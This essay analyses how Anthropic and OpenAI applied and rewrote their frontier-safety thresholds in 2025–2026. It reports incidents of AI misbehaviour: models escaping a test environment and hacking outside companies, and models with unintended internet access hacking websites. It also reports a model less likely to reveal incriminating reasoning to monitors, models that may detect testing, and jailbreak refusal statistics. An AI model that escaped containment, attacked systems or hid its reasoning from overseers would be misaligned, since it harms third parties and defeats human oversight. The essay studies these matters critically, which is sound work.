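Anthropic has not applied the same burden of proof at every level. At the lower threshold, doubt was enough for Anthropic to treat Opus 4 as though it had crossed. The next biological threshold concerns novel weapons, and a model crosses it if it can replace the rare specialists needed to develop them. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed this threshold, even though it called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

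The evidence for Mythos 5.1 was similarly mixed. In one exercise, teams that each paired a biologist with an expert in using AI models devised defences against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably distinguish the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise, which is close to what the threshold describes. But none of the experts who tried to misuse the model rated it as highly as a world-leading specialist. They found that it rarely produced new ideas and reassured users about real obstacles until challenged. Anthropic gave more weight to these weaknesses and decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, but still restricted access to some of its biology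 skills.

That may be the best reading of the evidence, but a company can also have a financial reason to prefer it. Stricter requirements can make a company more lenient in judging whether a model has crossed a threshold. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its earlier policy created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because doing so would have triggered very expensive protections or even a pause.

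The incentive is weakest when the safeguards are nearly ready. Anthropic said that it could introduce the protections it applied to Opus 4 at a reasonable cost. When it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI-research threshold, it already had the required security, and its main remaining task was to write a report. These decisions were responsible, but they don't show what the company would do if failing to rule out a threshold meant holding back a finished model for a year.

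If crossing a threshold required less of a company, the company would have less incentive to deny a crossing, but the commitment would also achieve less. A company could instead publish, before testing, how confident it must be that a model is below a threshold, and apply that standard to every threshold. Or it could let someone with no stake in the release decide whether the model has crossed one. Neither change would make the biology tests clearer, but the company could no longer choose its burden of proof after seeing what a crossing would require.

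## What did companies do when models reached their thresholds?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both treated models as having reached a threshold, and both responded with new safeguards. In the earlier cases the safeguards were nearly ready, so the companies could easily keep their promises. OpenAI faced a harder test in August 2026, when its framework called for halting development of a model the company was preparing to release.

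### Anthropic's stricter safeguards of May 2025

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could significantly help novices with biological weapons required the third level, ASL-3, which combined protections against misuse with stronger security for the model's weights. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

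Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed this threshold. It also narrowed the wording of the security standard that month. The main new protection against misuse was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic says it developed increasingly accurate classifiers to comply with its policy, and that the policy helped a growing staff see safeguards as a requirement for launching a model. It describes the cost only as "reasonable".

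Anthropic has an interest in saying that its policy worked, but its earlier plans support the claim. In October 2024, seven months before the activation, Anthropic was already building four layers of protection: limits on who gets access, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring of conversations, and a rapid response to new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). This is how teams would behave if they believed a missing safeguard would delay a launch. But because the classifiers were ready in time, nobody learned how long Anthropic would have held back Opus 4 without them.

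Anthropic also complied less fully than it appeared to at the time. According to Lü (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, a setting meant for internal use accidentally switched off the biological classifiers for about 50,000 outside contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. The contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with the models in that period. The setting also switched off logging, so Anthropic's routine monitoring missed the problem for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

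Anthropic disclosed this itself in August 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for doing so, but is troubled that a mistake on this scale could last so long, since there may be others like it. The case also shows that a precise requirement gives outsiders only limited help, because anyone could have recognised a missing classifier as a lapse, but only people with access to Anthropic's systems could have noticed that it was missing.

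### OpenAI's High ratings

In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High level in biology, at which its framework requires safeguards before release. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) recounts that in July OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High. OpenAI could respond this quickly partly because it started work on safeguards early. Under its framework, that work begins when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal determination.

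OpenAI prepared for the High level in cybersecurity in the same way. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems, and in November GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76%. In December, OpenAI said it was planning as though every new model could reach High. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. AI Productivity's *GPT-5.4 System Card* indicates that this was the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex.

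As with ASL-3, the company kept its promise when it already had most of what it needed. But the High rating in cybersecurity did include one demanding requirement. Before using a model on a large scale inside the company, OpenAI must protect against misalignment, meaning the model acting against its developer's intentions. This requirement is tied to large-scale internal use, which is different from testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI's production safeguards were off as part of the testing procedure. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have prevented the attack.

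### Astra reaches the Critical level

The April 2025 framework required a much more drastic response to a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI would have to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It had described a High standard in some detail but had not written a Critical one, and it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level.

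According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the models in the July attack hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services that OpenAI has not named. Astra, the model that later reached Critical, was not involved. OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let the runs resume case by case under new controls. It also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks.

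On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company introduced stricter security for its most capable models, began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, and paused only the internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

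On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller-scale training and looked for more evidence that its models were aligned. OpenAI also said it would revise the framework. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

Four days later OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws in the software component V8 that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it built an attack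 that took control of a computer when a well-protected browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

Taking over a real browser is far better evidence than biology tests can offer, because the attack has already succeeded. Few executives could have credibly denied that Astra was at least close to the threshold, so the company could be lenient only in how it responded.

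OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming the rating. It had decided that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". Most users got a version that refuses advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI at first gave the full abilities only to a small group of testers, and planned to give more defenders access later.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but a refusal rate alone is not enough to judge whether safeguards are sufficient, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. This overstates the danger, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has other protections, including classifiers and bans.

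OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack surrounding systems when given a very difficult task, as the models in the July incident had done. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to stress that the lack of failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere, partly because models may recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI had also found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which much of the new monitoring depends on.

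### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI continued some Astra training and evaluation that met the new requirements, along with product work and much of its research. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work in mid-August.

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what "halt further development" means. The plain reading is that nobody trains the model further until OpenAI has a Critical standard, and OpenAI did less than that. One possible defence is that the halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified suitable safeguards, and it announced stricter controls for Astra along with its initial finding. If those controls count, the halt ended almost immediately, except for activities that did not yet comply. Another possible defence is that the instruction appears in a column of "guidelines", while the main text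 requires only safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development.

OpenAI could also argue that Astra was never officially Critical without adequate safeguards. For most of August, OpenAI had neither confirmed nor ruled out that Astra was Critical. Its framework requires additional safeguards for models that the company forecasts will reach this level, but requires a halt only once a model reaches it. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold and announced in the same post that the safeguards were good enough for release.

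OpenAI did not make any of these arguments in its announcements. On 7 August it repeated the definition of the threshold but left out the instruction to halt. On 1 September it said a Critical rating called for "stronger safeguards during development and before release". OpenAI may have always meant this, but it is a much weaker promise than a halt, and the company adopted it without acknowledging a change.

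OpenAI also did not publish a Critical standard in any of its four announcements between 7 August and 3 September. It did say that safeguards at this level must robustly prevent malicious users from using Astra to attack well-defended systems, and must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own. OpenAI described many specific measures, such as stronger isolation of test environments and a rule that staff should pause a suspicious run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false.

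Outsiders can learn a lot from these details about what OpenAI did, but not how well the measures had to work. They don't know whether the company would have released Astra if the model had refused 85% of the jailbreaks, or 75%. An exact capability threshold would not have fixed this, because the framework made the halt depend on a standard that did not exist and left OpenAI to decide when it had met that standard.

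### The incident or the threshold?

Whatever prompted the measures, they burdened both OpenAI and its users. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work it monitors, and says that securing its research environments caused great cost and delay. Limiting Astra's abilities also hinders people who would use them for defence, and OpenAI warned that false alarms would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

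OpenAI's explanations differ, which makes it hard to tell how much of this was due to the threshold. On 18 August, it presented the training pause as a response to both the Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra. The same day, Forlini reports, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On 1 September, it said it had paused training after the attack to secure its systems. The table shows how OpenAI's statements link each measure to the attack and to the evidence about Astra.

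| Measure | What OpenAI linked it to |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs with code execution or internet tools | Hugging Face attack |
| Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Mainly the attack |
| Holding back the largest reinforcement learning run | Both |
| Pausing Astra activities that did not meet stricter security rules | Possible Critical rating |
| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools, beyond training and tests | Possible Critical rating |
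| Encrypting Astra's weights and tightening access to them | Possible Critical rating |
| Restricting access to advanced cybersecurity abilities | Critical rating |

A remark made before the Astra announcement suggests that the attack was enough to start the slowdown. At the Black Hat security conference in the first week of August, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had begun "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". OpenAI also explained some of the attack there. The conference took place earlier in the same week as the announcement, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

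The threshold still led OpenAI to apply stricter rules to Astra, which had not been involved in the attack, and to tell the public within a day that the model might be dangerous. But it cannot have delayed the release by more than four weeks, the time between the finding and the launch. Any delay was probably shorter, because OpenAI was still testing Astra in early August and might not have released it immediately anyway.

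Reactions were mostly favourable. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that "pacing" should mean giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not necessarily a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. But he told Axios for *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* that he expected the length and rigour of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside a company. Forlini noted that OpenAI had not yet published a full technical account of the attack, which made it hard to judge whether the new safeguards were adequate.

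### Anthropic decides that it need not pause

Four days before OpenAI disclosed its training pause, Anthropic reached the opposite conclusion about its own models. Its policy at the time, version 3.4, no longer contained the promise to pause. Anthropic had removed that promise in February, arguing that the world might become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections. In April it added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.

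The policy did require regular risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers its models up to mid-July. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It judged that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research, so its models had not reached that threshold. It concluded that it would not have to pause if it followed the report's safeguards, and that continuing to develop its models passed a cost-benefit test.

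The report also revealed an unreleased system that Anthropic calls Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, its best public model at the time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic said that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell, so withholding Model 2 was not necessarily a sign of restraint. Its staff were already using the model heavily for coding and generating data. The risk that a misaligned model sabotages AI research comes mainly from heavy use inside the company, so keeping Model 2 from customers does little to reduce it.

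Anthropic did take some precautions with Model 2, holding a review before staff could use it widely and first trying it in places with better controls. It also admitted it was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models.

Mowshowitz thought the risk from misalignment was at least "low" and was inclined to call it "medium". He doubted Anthropic's assurance that its monitoring would catch a seriously misaligned model. In one evaluation, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the internet in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. He also objected to Anthropic's statement that it would invest in stronger protection against one kind of sabotage if necessary. He wanted an if-then commitment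 that specified when the investment would become necessary and what Anthropic would then do.

METR reviewed the section on misalignment only lightly. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) say they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its conclusions.

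Responding to the comparison with OpenAI, Anthropic said that its commitment to safety had not changed and that its safeguards prevented the sort of behaviour that might call for a pause. This reply has some merit, because OpenAI's incident was worse. OpenAI's models had broken out of their test environment, while Anthropic had given its models internet access by mistake. Anthropic may therefore have had less reason to pause.

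The old promise might not have required a pause either. It applied only when a model reached a threshold for which Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards, and the company did not think that any of its models had done so. But Anthropic had become less sure of that judgement for AI research and novel biological weapons. Under the old policy, finding that a model had reached such a threshold could have obliged the company to stop. In August 2026 its executives could instead weigh the costs and benefits of stopping. Anthropic had already called in June for leading laboratories to coordinate a pause. According to a summary from Fudan University, it argued that a laboratory which stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety aims.

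OpenAI's slowdown provides some evidence on this argument. OpenAI held back its largest training run for weeks while its main rival did not, and it still released a leading model in early September. A company can therefore make a short, partial pause and remain competitive. The slowdown also worried people for the reason Anthropic gave. An analyst told Axios that Anthropic would probably be the first to build artificial general intelligence if it did not pause too.

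### Restraint without a threshold

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave only limited access to a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing, although no threshold required it to hold the model back. It released a safer version of Mythos in June. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that launch.

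The main concern appears to have been cybersecurity, since Mythos was Anthropic's most capable model in that field. Yet Anthropic's scaling policy had no threshold for cyberattacks, and its formal risk assessment of Mythos Preview rated the overall risk "very low", though higher than for earlier models. Anthropic's thresholds therefore did not require it to keep the model from most customers. It did so because its leaders thought a wider release unwise, or feared the consequences for the company if something went wrong.

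OpenAI gave up more in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Unlike capability evaluations, alignment tests examine how a model tends to behave, and OpenAI's framework sets no minimum score for them.

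The Critical threshold may have contributed indirectly. After the first Astra reached it, OpenAI said that models with such abilities must meet a very high standard of alignment, because they could do serious harm even without a malicious user. As a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra was probably equally capable. If so, its behaviour in alignment tests mattered more than a weaker model's would have, and the threshold made alignment a condition of release without specifying how much was enough.

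Mowshowitz says he now takes companies' thresholds seriously but not literally. He expects a company to change a threshold, or find another way to ignore it, if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects the company to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed the threshold even if it falls just short. On this view, a threshold mostly shows what the company was worried about when it set the threshold, and the company acts on its current judgement.

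The cases fit this view well. Anthropic restricted Mythos without a threshold, and OpenAI interpreted an instruction to halt as permission to continue with better safeguards. In each case the company did roughly what a cautious management might have chosen anyway. It would be clear that a threshold had an effect of its own if a company accepted a long delay that its leaders considered pointless, only because they had promised it. Mowshowitz thinks companies should sometimes do this to set an example. The closest example is that Anthropic published its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 because it had promised such reports when it launched the previous model, but writing a report is a much smaller burden than delaying a product.

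Thresholds have a clearer effect on what the public finds out, and when. OpenAI announced that Astra might be Critical the day after reaching that conclusion, and the label gave journalists and officials a specific question to ask about the release. The public learned about Model 2 only from Anthropic's periodic report, when the company's staff were already relying on the model. Anthropic had set no deadline and made no promise about such a model, so nobody could accuse it of breaking a commitment.

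## How have companies rewritten their thresholds and commitments?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic deleted that sentence in February 2026. A company can avoid breaking a commitment by deleting it first, so a record of compliance means little to anyone who doesn't know how the text has changed.

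### Anthropic's revisions

The table lists the main changes to Anthropic's scaling policy since the first version of September 2023. The descriptions mostly follow the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A change counts as stronger if it makes Anthropic do more about the same model or lets outsiders see more of what Anthropic does. It counts as weaker if it does the opposite, and as unclear if it does some of both or depends heavily on how Anthropic applies it.

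| Version | Main change | Coding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A model able to replicate on its own triggers more tests, no longer stricter safeguards | Weaker | The same model requires less |
| 2.0 | New threshold for speeding up AI research | Stronger | Covers a danger that had no threshold |
| 2.0 | Six months of improvements to a model, up from three, can pass before full tests | Weaker | Less frequent testing |
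| 2.0 | Anthropic must argue that a model is far from a threshold, but no longer runs tests named in advance | Unclear | Heavier burden of proof, freer choice of tests |
| 2.0 | Safeguard standards describe results instead of listing measures | Unclear | Harder to satisfy mechanically, harder to check |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping states' weapons programmes, and two AI-research thresholds in place of one | Stronger | More points at which safeguards must rise |
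| 2.1 | No promise to define the next safety level's tests in advance | Weaker | More is left until a model is close |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Weaker | Fewer thieves to guard against |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause | Weaker | Missing safeguards no longer stop a model |
| 3.0 | Higher security becomes a recommendation to the industry | Weaker | Anthropic need not provide it alone |
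| 3.0 | Lower AI-research threshold dropped | Weaker | A model can advance further before anything happens |
| 3.0 | Regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals | Stronger | Outsiders see more, including about unreleased models |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI-research threshold redefined | Unclear | Narrower meaning of "doubling", but more ways to cross |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trustees can demand outside review and must approve reviewers | Stronger | Executives have less control over review |
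| 3.3, May 2026 | Threshold for novel weapons redefined | Unclear | Requires more ability but less severe harm |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI progress must also be twice its fastest earlier pace | Weaker | The threshold is harder to reach |
| 3.4 | At least 200 employees see full risk reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Weaker | Fewer potential objectors |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a report | Stronger | Readers know that something is missing |

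Nine of these 18 changes weakened the policy, five strengthened it and four are unclear. These totals are only a rough guide, because a footnote about insiders counts as much as the removal of the promise to pause, and another reader might divide the revisions differently. The subjects of the changes are more revealing. Since the start of 2026, every change that strengthened the policy has concerned reporting or review, while four of the five that weakened it concerned when Anthropic must act or what it must do.

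Version 2.0 followed a review in which Anthropic admitted four lapses in the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. It had also not designed its tests in one area to leave the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). Anthropic promised to track its compliance better, but it also relaxed both of these requirements. It doubled the interval between tests, and it dropped the sixfold margin because nobody could measure such a margin reliably. Both decisions are defensible. The three-day delay did no harm, and Anthropic thought that rushing made tests worse. But a company that relaxes the requirements it has missed will comply more often without becoming more careful.

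The change in version 2.2 is harder to defend as a lesson from experience. It took effect on 14 May 2025, and later that month Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. The old standard for protecting the model's weights from theft excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users bypassing the model's safeguards, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to it. That may well be true, but it was just as true in October 2024, when Anthropic wrote the standard, and the company amended the standard only when it was about to have to comply.

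### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic's earlier policy tied each threshold to a set of required safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) instead lists separately, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and what it thinks every developer should do to keep catastrophic risks low.

The lists differ most for the AI-research threshold. Anthropic recommends that a developer past this threshold be able to argue convincingly that nobody, including its own chief executive and users backed by the most powerful states, could use or steal its model to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also be able to argue that the model has no dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic's own plan is to do ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical AI development, test its models' behaviour systematically and get better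 at finding holes in its safeguards. Anthropic could do all of this and still have a model that a foreign intelligence service could steal.

The earlier policy had implied protection against that kind of theft. Its fourth safety level was roughly equivalent to Security Level 4 on a scale by RAND, an American research institute, and would have defended the weights against state-backed attackers. This standard now appears only among the recommendations. Version 3.0 reduced Anthropic's future commitments, but it kept the ASL-3 protections and, as Williams and Freund stress, lowered none of the safeguards already in place.

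Anthropic also replaced its two AI-research thresholds with one. Crossing the lower one, which concerned the work of entry-level researchers, had required an "affirmative case" explaining how Anthropic had dealt with the risk of a misaligned model. Version 3.0 kept only the higher one, which it defined as a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic removed the lower threshold two weeks after saying, on 10 February, that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed it. But the removal spared Anthropic little work, since it had already published a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without giving a reason.

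In return, the public got risk reports every three to six months. These must cover some models that only Anthropic's staff can use and explain why the company thinks the benefits of continuing justify the risks. If a model has crossed the AI-research threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public report, an outside expert must review the full version. Anthropic also began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists dated safety goals. The company grades its own progress on these goals and says they are "not hard commitments".

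### Why Anthropic did it

Anthropic said it rewrote its policy partly because ambiguous test results had given it a weak case for asking others to act. It also said that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that a single company might find the higher safeguards impossible to implement. RAND describes its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for this, since outsiders would have found a lenient definition much harder to notice than a new policy.

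Holden Karnofsky, who helped invent if-then commitments, joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says a voluntary pause was never a core goal. He had wanted the policies to make companies prepare safeguards urgently, to try out practices that laws might later require, and to build agreement about the risks.

Karnofsky thinks the policy partly succeeded in making Anthropic prepare. Blocking requests for help with biological weapons meant changing the systems serving the model, handling customers' complaints about false alarms, deciding who could have exemptions, and getting partner companies to run the same classifiers. These jobs belonged to different teams with other priorities. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy or something very similar, though he is unsure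 whether the result was worth the effort.

The next safety level had the opposite effect. Anthropic's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to have the required security ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. He didn't think Anthropic should do that while others carried on, and he found that the prospect distorted the company's planning and its assessment of risk. He concluded that an ambitious public target motivates people if they can achieve it, but can do harm if it is out of reach.

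The Roadmap follows this advice, and Anthropic has met several of its goals. In February 2026 it promised to develop, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would at least match the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the completion date as 6 October 2026. Another goal was to launch "moonshot" security projects, which Anthropic had done by 2 April, less than six weeks after the new policy took effect. But launching a project is easier than making it work. Anthropic chose these goals partly because it expected to achieve them, and it no longer promises to delay a model if it misses them.

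### A mixed verdict and an angry one

Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, disliked version 3.0 at first but came to like it more. They thought Anthropic could pause as promised, keep the promise but use an exception to avoid pausing, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that nobody will follow. They also valued the new reports, particularly those on models used only inside the company.

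Williams and Freund still expected the change to make a dangerous release more likely. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously enough to lose money over it. Publishing a report that the risk is unacceptable, along with a justification for going ahead, will not have the same effect. They also pointed out that Anthropic could easily have promised more, such as minimum spending on its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the reports. They were not more alarmed partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, which suggests that the old promise was weak too.

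Other critics felt deceived. One told Karnofsky that Anthropic employees had said to him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus, who was tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Another said that people had relied on the promise when choosing their careers. Karnofsky conceded that it had been easy to get this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. But he noted that the company had always been free to revise the policy, and said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom. Nobody can now check those private conversations, but version 2.2 does contain the words "public commitment", and readers who took them at face value were not being careless.

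The same critic argued that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the conditions at any time. Karnofsky answered that he had begun pushing for the new version in February 2025 and that it had taken a year of hard work. But the obstacles to rewriting the policy were inside Anthropic, and the people who had relied on the promise had no say in whether to drop it.

### How the escape clauses widened

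Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which Williams and Freund found in a footnote. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI could help to prevent it. The second version allowed this if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. An ordinary competitor could meet this condition without any emergency. Anthropic said that in that case it would also press the American government to regulate.

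In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic reversed the default. It had previously promised strong safeguards unless its rivals were lax, but it now promises modest ones unless its rivals are strict or it has a clear lead. The change matters most when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing, which it acknowledges in the policy will often be the case. That uncertainty used to count in favour of the strong safeguards, because Anthropic could not show that the exception applied, but it now leaves only Anthropic's own plans in place.

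The conditions for a delay are demanding. Anthropic must have, or be about to have, a model past the AI-research threshold, and one of two further conditions must hold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good. If only one competitor introduces a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but might not delay.

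OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. It applies only once a rival has released a dangerous system, which makes it narrower than the clause in the second version of Anthropic's policy. Google's February 2025 framework has a looser clause, under which Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

Anthropic rewrote its policy without ever invoking its own clause, as one would expect if companies find it embarrassing to invoke such a clause. Williams and Freund add that the clause would also have given Anthropic a reason to claim that its models added little to the overall risk, even if they added a lot.

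### Edits to two thresholds in 2026

After February 2026, Anthropic changed its thresholds for novel weapons and AI research in ways that few people outside the field would notice.

Under version 3.0, a model crossed the weapons threshold if it could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert support to cause damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since version 3.3, the model must be able to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, but the damage need only be comparable to that of COVID-19. A model that makes an expert team somewhat faster might therefore have crossed only the old threshold, while one that replaces a specialist in developing a weapon as deadly as COVID-19, but no deadlier, would cross only the new one. Anthropic said the new wording better matched the danger it had in mind. Its later judgement that Mythos 5 did not reach the new threshold depended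 on what it means to replace a specialist.

Anthropic revised the AI-research threshold twice. Readers of version 3.0 had pointed out that doubling the rate of progress could mean doubling either how fast AI improves or how much researchers get done. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) specified how fast AI improves. That is harder to double, because researchers who get twice as much done don't necessarily make AI improve twice as fast. But the new version also added another way for AI to cross the threshold, by replacing all of Anthropic's researchers, and it allowed the company to act on a doubling it expected but had not yet observed.

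Under version 3.1, progress had to be twice as fast as Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI. Since version 3.4, it must also be twice as fast as the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without such help. Suppose, for illustration, that the fastest earlier pace was a ninefold improvement a year, that progress without much help from AI would by now have slowed to fourfold, and that actual progress is sixteenfold. Doubling the pace means making two years of progress in one, so sixteenfold (four times four) meets the speed requirement in version 3.1, but version 3.4 requires 81-fold (nine times nine). Anthropic also replaced a condition that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration with one that this "seems likely".

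Anthropic says it made the edit because it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. If AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown from other causes, progress may continue at the same rate. The reason is coherent, but the edit took effect on 8 July 2026, a week before the date on which Anthropic assessed its models for its August risk report. That report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models as of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's confidential figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not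 crossed it. When a result is this close, small changes in wording can decide the answer, but nothing published shows whether the older wording would have given a different one.

### Anthropic meets the threshold

Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the AI-research threshold. It had filed in October to sell shares to the public, and according to Zinner, it wrote in an amendment of 10 November that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, and did not think its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. Two days after the amendment, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

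Under version 2.2, such a finding about a model would have required Anthropic to have security against state-backed thieves or to stop, unless it used its escape clause. Under version 3.4, Anthropic had to pursue the plans in its own list, and it said it was still evaluating the implications.

The announcement also supports Karnofsky's prediction that a company would assess its models more honestly if the results did not trigger consequences it considered unreasonable. Nine months after removing those consequences, Anthropic used the provision about expected progress that it had added in April to declare that it had met a threshold before any released model had clearly crossed it. But securities law may have encouraged this candour more than the new policy did, because a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides an important risk from investors.

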